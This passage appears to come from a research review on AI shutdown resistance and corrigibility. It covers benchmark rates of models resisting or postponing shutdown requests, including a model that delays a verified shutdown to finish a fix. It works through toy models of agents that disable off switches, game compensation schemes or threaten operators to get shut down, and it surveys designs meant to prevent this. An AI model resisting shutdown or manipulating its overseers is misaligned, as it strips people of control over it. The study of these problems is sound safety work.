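| **Qwen 3.8 27B** | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| **Kimi K3** | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| **Fable 5** | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| **Grok 4.6** | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

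Fable 5's results suggest that it doubted where the requests came from. It failed to stop in 23% of tests without a signature check and in none of the tests with one, and it almost never obeyed a forged request. Termination aversion alone would not predict this difference, because a verified request would shut the agent down just as an unverified one would. The comparison is imperfect because the tests without a check also used fewer points in each recording.

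Doubt about whether a request is genuine cannot explain every failure, because 61% of non-compliant responses in the developer conversations came after the model had confirmed that it was. Some of these models were still trying to finish their work. In one coding test, Kimi K3 verified a shutdown request and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a completed fix. Other failures were probably misunderstandings. In 18.5% of non-compliant responses in the developer conversations, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

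Compliance also depended on how the request was worded. Non-compliance was lowest in all three settings when the message said that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the model's changes, so there was no longer any reason to finish. In the developer conversations, 0.3% of responses to this message were non-compliant, compared with 2.7% for a plain request to stop. Neither message mentioned shutting the model down, so the difference probably has more to do with the unfinished work than with survival.

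The reasons models gave for continuing were often that the request seemed suspicious, that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. But they gave no reason in about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench, and Biyani and colleagues warn that a stated reason does not establish the real motive. Their tests also cover only requests that have already arrived, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would count as fully compliant.

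### Varying risk and shutdown separately

These experiments show little about risk aversion over outcomes, because they do not vary how uncertain the results are for other people. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measure it directly in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* by offering models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a coin flip that pays 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the flip at about 7.6 tokens, below its average payoff of 10, which makes it risk-averse. GPT-5.6 valued it at about 9.5, which Mikaelson and colleagues count as risk-neutral because the sure amounts were whole numbers. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than other leading models.

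They also vary whether the payoff goes to a user, another model or the model itself. Shutdown is not among their variations, but it would be simple to add. Suppose an agent can tidy a company's files by either of two methods. One is worth a sure amount, and the other is equally likely to be worth $100 or nothing. The experimenter varies the sure amount until the agent is indifferent between the methods, then repeats the test with shutdown following neither method, both methods, only the sure method or only the gamble.

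The table shows the sure amount at which each of four agents would be indifferent. The risk-averse agents have CARA utility with α = 0.01.

| Agent | Shutdown after neither or both | Only after the sure method | Only after the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk-neutral, D = 0** | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| **Risk-neutral, D = 10** | $50 | $60 | $40 |
| **Risk-averse, D = 0** | $38 | $38 | $38 |
| **Risk-averse, D = 0.05** | $38 | $46 | $31 |

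The first column measures outcome risk aversion, and the differences between columns measure termination aversion. Comparing "neither" with "both" also tests whether the agent cares what happens to the files after it is shut down. An agent that didn't care, like the agents in the survival bandit, would become indifferent between the methods when both led to shutdown.

To exclude the other motives, the experimenter should schedule the shutdown for after the job and have an equally good system take over any later work. The instructions should allow either method, so that the agent can stay on without disobeying anyone. The experimenter should also repeat the test with another model facing shutdown instead of the agent. If the answers stayed the same, the agent would be reacting to shutdown in general rather than to its own. Even then, the results would mean little if the agent did not believe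 anyone would really switch it off.

Testing the four shutdown conditions with the eleven sure amounts and 50 repetitions that Mikaelson and colleagues use would take 2,200 choices per model. That is small compared with the 63,000 tests in *ShutdownMod*, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

The experiment that comes closest to separating risk aversion from aversion to shutdown is a variation by Migliarini and colleagues, in which the current system is more likely than its replacement to write malicious code. Across six models, the average self-preservation rate was 52%, compared with 56% in the original version. The rate rose for three models and fell for three. Because staying on was always the more dangerous choice, the test cannot show what a model would do if its own shutdown made a bad outcome more likely.

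## How can designers build in caution without building in self-preservation?

Designers can rarely tell an agent's motives from its behaviour, so they have tried to set those motives in advance. In the model with two utility curves, one for "on" and one for "off", they want both curves to bend, so that the agent is cautious, but with no gap between them, so that it doesn't prefer being on to being off. Some methods target caution, such as having an agent plan for the worst case or penalising it for side effects, and others target the preference about shutdown. Several methods meant to change only one of these attitudes also change the other.

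### Planning for the worst reward function

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) consider a designer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt but forgets about lava, so her reward function does not cover it. If the robot later encounters lava and takes the function literally, it may drive straight through.

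The paper's robot treats the written function as evidence of what Alice wants. It assumes that she is more likely to write a function if the resulting behaviour in her tests suits her true wishes:

P(written function, given true function) ∝ e^(β × average true reward in the tests)

Here β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Possible true reward functions that make lava terrible, harmless or wonderful all fit her tests equally well, because the test maps had no lava. The robot therefore remains unsure about lava but fairly sure about grass.

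Uncertainty alone would not keep the robot off the lava. Suppose the route around the lava is worth 8, and the direct route is worth 10 plus an unknown amount for the lava, equally likely to be −20 or +20. A robot that compares averages takes the direct route, because 10 is more than 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot judges each route by its lowest reward across the reward functions it considers, so it compares −10 with 8 and goes around. They call this risk-averse planning, though it is the same worst-case rule that explained the bets on Ellsberg's urn.

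In the paper's simulations, the robot avoided lava far more often than one that took the reward function literally, even when it had no sensor for lava. It did worse when a classifier had already sorted the terrain into the three types Alice knew about. The method also makes the robot avoid pleasant surprises, such as a pot of gold, and it works only if the robot considers some reward function close to the true one.

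The worst-case rule can also affect the robot's attitude to shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the rule needs a reference point, because the zero of a reward function is arbitrary. Suppose the robot considers two reward functions. Under the first, carrying on is worth 6 and being off is worth 2. Under the second, carrying on is worth 3 and being off is worth 5.

| Reference point | Worst case for carrying on | Worst case for being off | Choice |
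|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 3 | 2 | Carry on |
| **Being off** | −2 | 0 | Switch off |
| **Carrying on** | 0 | −4 | Carry on |

The reference option always scores 0, and the alternative must be better under both functions to replace it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several references. With the starting position as the reference, the robot stays put when its reward estimates vary widely. Using the average behaviour in training as the reference worked best for avoiding lava, but a robot with that reference might avoid an unfamiliar shutdown as a departure from routine.

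Later work also uses reference points. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists comparison with a baseline as one of several ways to compute a cautious policy. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models by penalising departures from a reference model, more heavily where the reward estimates are uncertain. This makes the trained model less likely to do worse than the reference model. By the same logic, the trained model would tend to keep the reference model's response to shutdown, good or bad, wherever those estimates were uncertain.

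Uncertainty about rewards also doesn't guarantee that an agent will accept correction. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) imagine an agent that has the goal of maximising people's "internal satisfaction" but must learn the details. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants worked better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

### Penalties for side effects

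Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward function is right for the training environment, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). They study a method that does not need this assumption. The designer subtracts a penalty for changing the world:

total reward = task reward − weight × distance from a baseline

With a suitable weight, a robot will walk around a vase to avoid breaking it but will still break eggs to make an omelette. The designer has to choose the baseline and how to measure distance from it.

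In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) measure distance by how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. They call their method attainable utility preservation. The other goals can be random, because an action such as breaking expensive equipment affects many goals at once. In one test, five random goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck.

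But an agent that is off can't achieve any of these goals, so shutdown counts as a very large change. Suppose people will soon shut an agent down unless it disables its off switch. Disabling the switch lets it finish a task worth 1. Its average ability to achieve other goals is 1 while it is running and 0 while it is off. The penalty has a weight of 2. The table shows how the agent scores each option.

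| Baseline | Changes that count | Disable the switch | Allow shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting state** | Gains and losses | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| **Starting state** | Losses only | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| **Doing nothing** | Losses only | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| **Doing nothing** | Gains and losses | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Without any impact penalty, the agent would favor disabling the switch by a margin of 1, for purely instrumental reasons. An impact penalty with the starting state as its baseline raises the margin to 3. The designer wanted to protect vases but has added the equivalent of a termination penalty, D, of 2.

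If the baseline is what would happen were the agent to do nothing, a shutdown that was already coming doesn't count as a change. The agent still disables the switch if only lost options count against it, because staying on gives it more options than the baseline. It allows the shutdown only if gained options count against it too. This combination doesn't make the agent seek shutdown, because if nobody were about to switch it off, switching itself off would lower its score by 2.

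Turner and colleagues tested these choices in a gridworld called Correction. The agent can reach its goal only by disabling an off switch within two steps, so the best result is to leave the switch alone and fail the task.

| Version | Baseline | Changes that count | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attainable utility preservation** | Doing nothing from the current step on | Gains and losses | Leaves it alone |
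| **Inaction** | Never having acted | Gains and losses | Leaves it alone |
| **Decrease** | Doing nothing from the current step on | Losses only | Disables it |
| **Relative reachability** | Never having acted | Losses only | Disables it |
| **Starting state** | Starting state | Gains and losses | Disables it |
| **Model-free** | Doing nothing for one step | Gains and losses | Disables it |
| **Standard** | No penalty | None | Disables it |

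The baseline determines the result only when the penalty covers gains as well as losses. The model-free version fails because it does not look far enough ahead. Suppose one of the other goals gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is running, with a discount factor of 0.996. Under that goal, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch then, so the penalty is only 1. The successful versions simulate doing nothing for several more steps, by which time the agent would be off and the difference would be large.

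The "never having acted" baseline passes this test but fails in another gridworld, where an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. With this baseline, the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, so that the vase breaks as it would have without the agent. Making a new comparison at each step removes the incentive to put the vase back.

Krakovna and colleagues used the same off-switch environment but found that agents with a starting-state baseline left the switch alone. They suggest this is because disabling the switch is irreversible. Their result may also differ from Turner and colleagues' because Turner's agents look ahead to the options they would lose after shutdown, whereas the penalties for Krakovna's agents stop when the run ends. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalising both gains and losses did not have the same benefit in a gridworld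 where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the run. As with shifts in reward, whether the agent avoids shutdown depends on how the designer represents being off.

Penalising gains also discourages useful changes, and can even discourage the agent from finishing its task. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the run and removes every other option, so the net reward for finishing is 1 minus the weight of the penalty. If the weight is above 1, the agent never finishes.

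### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Designers could try to prevent resistance by penalising an agent for blocking its shutdown button. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would still have a motive to stay on, and would look for ways to do so that the penalty did not cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element.

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposes removing an AI system's motive to resist being shut down. He imagines a person holding a detonator, ready to blow up the system if it turns against people. If the system values being blown up as much as continuing to run, it has no reason to seize the detonator.

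Suppose an agent expects to earn 40 if it keeps running. If shutdown is worth 0, it has a reason to prevent it. If shutdown is worth 60, it has a reason to cause it, perhaps by doing something alarming. It is indifferent only at 40, and that figure goes out of date as soon as its prospects change. Soares and colleagues therefore adjust the compensation after each action:

compensation = (expected task utility if nobody presses the button) − (expected shutdown utility if somebody does)

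This compensation removes the whole gap between "on" and "off", whether the gap comes from unfinished work or from termination aversion, so designers do not need to know the agent's motive. But the amount has to be right. Carey shows that the agent may still avoid the point where people can press the button if the compensation matches only the reward it expects once it gets there. He suggests matching the reward it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

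Soares and colleagues prove that even an agent with the correct formula behaves, until somebody presses the button, exactly as if it believed nobody would press it. It will therefore give up nothing to keep its shutdown mechanism working. If it writes software for construction machinery, it won't spend even a second on making the machines stop safely when people shut the agent down.

The agent may also arrange its own shutdown to avoid bad news. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected task utility if the button isn't pressed is 10. The compensation for shutdown also rises to 10, so the agent values the plan at 10.

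This method for removing self-preservation also defeats risk aversion over outcomes, which makes the agent reckless. If the agent is offered a sure 8 instead of the toss, it still builds the arm and takes the gamble. No CARA utility function prevents this, however risk-averse, because the agent compares u(10) with u(8) and ignores what happens on tails.

Later designs address some of these problems. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates a related agent in toy universes and proves that it accepts correction in a broad range of them. *Human Control* (2023) describes causal indifference, which also removes the agent's incentive to influence the shutdown instruction. But it gives the agent a reason to stay prepared for shutdown and to avoid building agents that would ignore the instruction. The paper concludes that no algorithm developed so far for this purpose meets all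 of Soares and colleagues' criteria.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims to come closer with a method that modifies any goal so that the agent shuts down on command, neither prevents nor causes the command, and otherwise pursues the goal. An extension addresses the remaining condition, that any new agents the agent creates should behave the same way.

### Agents that want to be switched off

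Shutdown-seeking agents have the goal of being shut down, and they do their tasks so that people will remove the barriers to shutdown. Goldstein and Pamela Robinson argue that reinforcement learning could produce such agents, and that this goal avoids some of the dangerous instrumental motives that other goals create. The goal also provides a trip wire: an agent that became able to get past the barriers would shut itself down, which would alert its operators to the new ability.

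The main worry is that the agent will cause trouble so that people switch it off. Suppose shutdown is worth 100 to the agent and it discounts each step of delay by a factor of 0.9. If honest work takes ten steps, shutdown at the end is worth about 35 now. If threatening the operators has a 50% chance of getting it shut down at the next step, the threat is worth at least 45. The agent would therefore make the threat unless something else discouraged it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their approach can overcome this problem.

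In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) warn that an agent that wants to be off may also want to stay off, and could do serious harm to prevent anyone from restarting it.

### Comparing only lives of the same length

Thornley and colleagues propose that an agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. The agent may prefer five coins to two if both lives last eight steps, but has no preference between a life of four steps and one of eight, however many coins each contains. By their definition, an agent prefers an option if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

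Having no preference between the two lives differs from valuing them equally. An agent that valued them equally would prefer the longer life if it contained one extra coin, which would give it a reason to resist shutdown. This agent still has no preference when the coin is added. Its preferences are incomplete, so the theorems in *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024), which suggest that agents will often try to cause or prevent shutdown, do not apply to it.

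Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that picks between lifespans at random would not resist shutdown half the time, because real actions only change the probabilities of different lifespans, and the agent will not give anything up to change them. For example, it would allow a likely shutdown rather than spend one coin on blocking the button.

| | Chance of a short life | Coins in a short life | Coins in a long life |
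|---|---|---|---|
| **Allow shutdown** | 90% | 2 | 5 |
| **Block the button** | 10% | 1 | 4 |

An agent that maximises its average number of coins blocks the shutdown button, because that raises the average from 2.3 to 3.7. Thornley and colleagues' agent compares only lives of the same length. Blocking the button leaves it one coin worse off whether its life is short or long, so it allows the shutdown.

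To train this behaviour, Thornley and colleagues run an agent through the same gridworld many times and reduce its reward for lifespans it has already chosen often. With two possible lifespans, they multiply the reward in each run by

0.9^(times it has chosen this lifespan − half the number of earlier runs)

If the agent has chosen the short life three times and the long life once, another short life multiplies its reward by 0.9 and a long one by about 1.11. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it cannot deliberately alternate. The best policy is to choose each lifespan half the time and collect as many coins as possible in both.

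In their main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best agent presses the button half the time, collecting a coin worth 2 in the short runs and one worth 3 in the long runs. Agents trained for 131,072 runs learned to collect coins effectively and to vary how long their runs lasted. They needed few extra training runs compared with agents that received an ordinary reward. The result is encouraging, but the agents chose between four movements on a small grid, so it is only weak evidence about language models.

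The proposal allows risk aversion over outcomes because designers can choose the agent's preferences among lives of the same length. For example, they could apply a CARA curve to the coins in those lives. The agent would then be cautious about coins without a reason to pay for a longer life.

Its neutrality has a drawback. An agent that never makes an effort to change its lifespan won't make one to repair a broken off switch or to ask for shutdown when it is doing damage. Thorstad drops the usual requirement that an agent never encourage its own shutdown, because encouraging it may be desirable if the agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. If the office agent discovered that it was deleting the wrong files, it could still stop the deletion despite its neutrality. But if only a shutdown could stop the deletion, the agent might not make the effort to call the administrator.

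### Putting the attitudes into words

Developers of language models can also write down how a model should behave and train it accordingly. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* lists self-preservation and evading shutdown among the aims its assistant must not adopt. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine people's ability to shut it down. Clear wording can have a large effect, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda found when they clarified Gemini 2.5 Pro's instructions about shutdown.

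Developers need to give an agent separate rules for caution and for shutdown. Suppose they tell an agent to accept a slightly lower average result for less variance. The agent has a task worth 40 and a 10% chance of being shut down before finishing, so its average result is 36. Disabling the off switch would take effort worth 5 and guarantee a result of 35. A risk-neutral agent would leave the switch alone, but an agent that followed the rule literally would disable it, because a possible shutdown makes the result less certain. The developers would need to add that the agent must never reduce risk by interfering with shutdown.

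### When stopping is the dangerous option

"When in doubt, stop" is a sensible rule for an agent about to delete files, because the files will still be there after a delay, but not for the cooling pumps in case B, where stopping causes the worst outcome. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road that will crash if its agent does nothing. A penalty measured against doing nothing would not discourage the agent from spilling coffee, since the crash would spill it anyway. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say this kind of default is hard to define for tasks in general.

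Soares and colleagues raise the same problem for agents that obey shutdown orders. If an agent is putting up a building, halting all its machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but safely dismantling the unfinished structure could keep parts of the agent running for days.

Suppose an agent operating a crane has a load in the air and is 70% sure it is the right one. Moving the wrong load would cause damage of 20, so carrying on has an expected loss of 6. Freezing with the load in the air has an expected loss of 10, while lowering it to the ground before stopping loses only 1. An agent that interprets "stop" as "freeze" chooses the worst of the three options.

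Letting an agent finish safely before it shuts down creates a loophole, because an agent averse to being shut down could keep finding reasons why stopping was still dangerous. Designers can narrow the loophole by deciding in advance what a safe stop involves for each job and how long it may take. An agent operating a crane might have one minute to lower its load, after which a separate mechanism would shut the agent off and hold the load in place. For a reactor, that mechanism would have to keep the pumps running after the agent was off.
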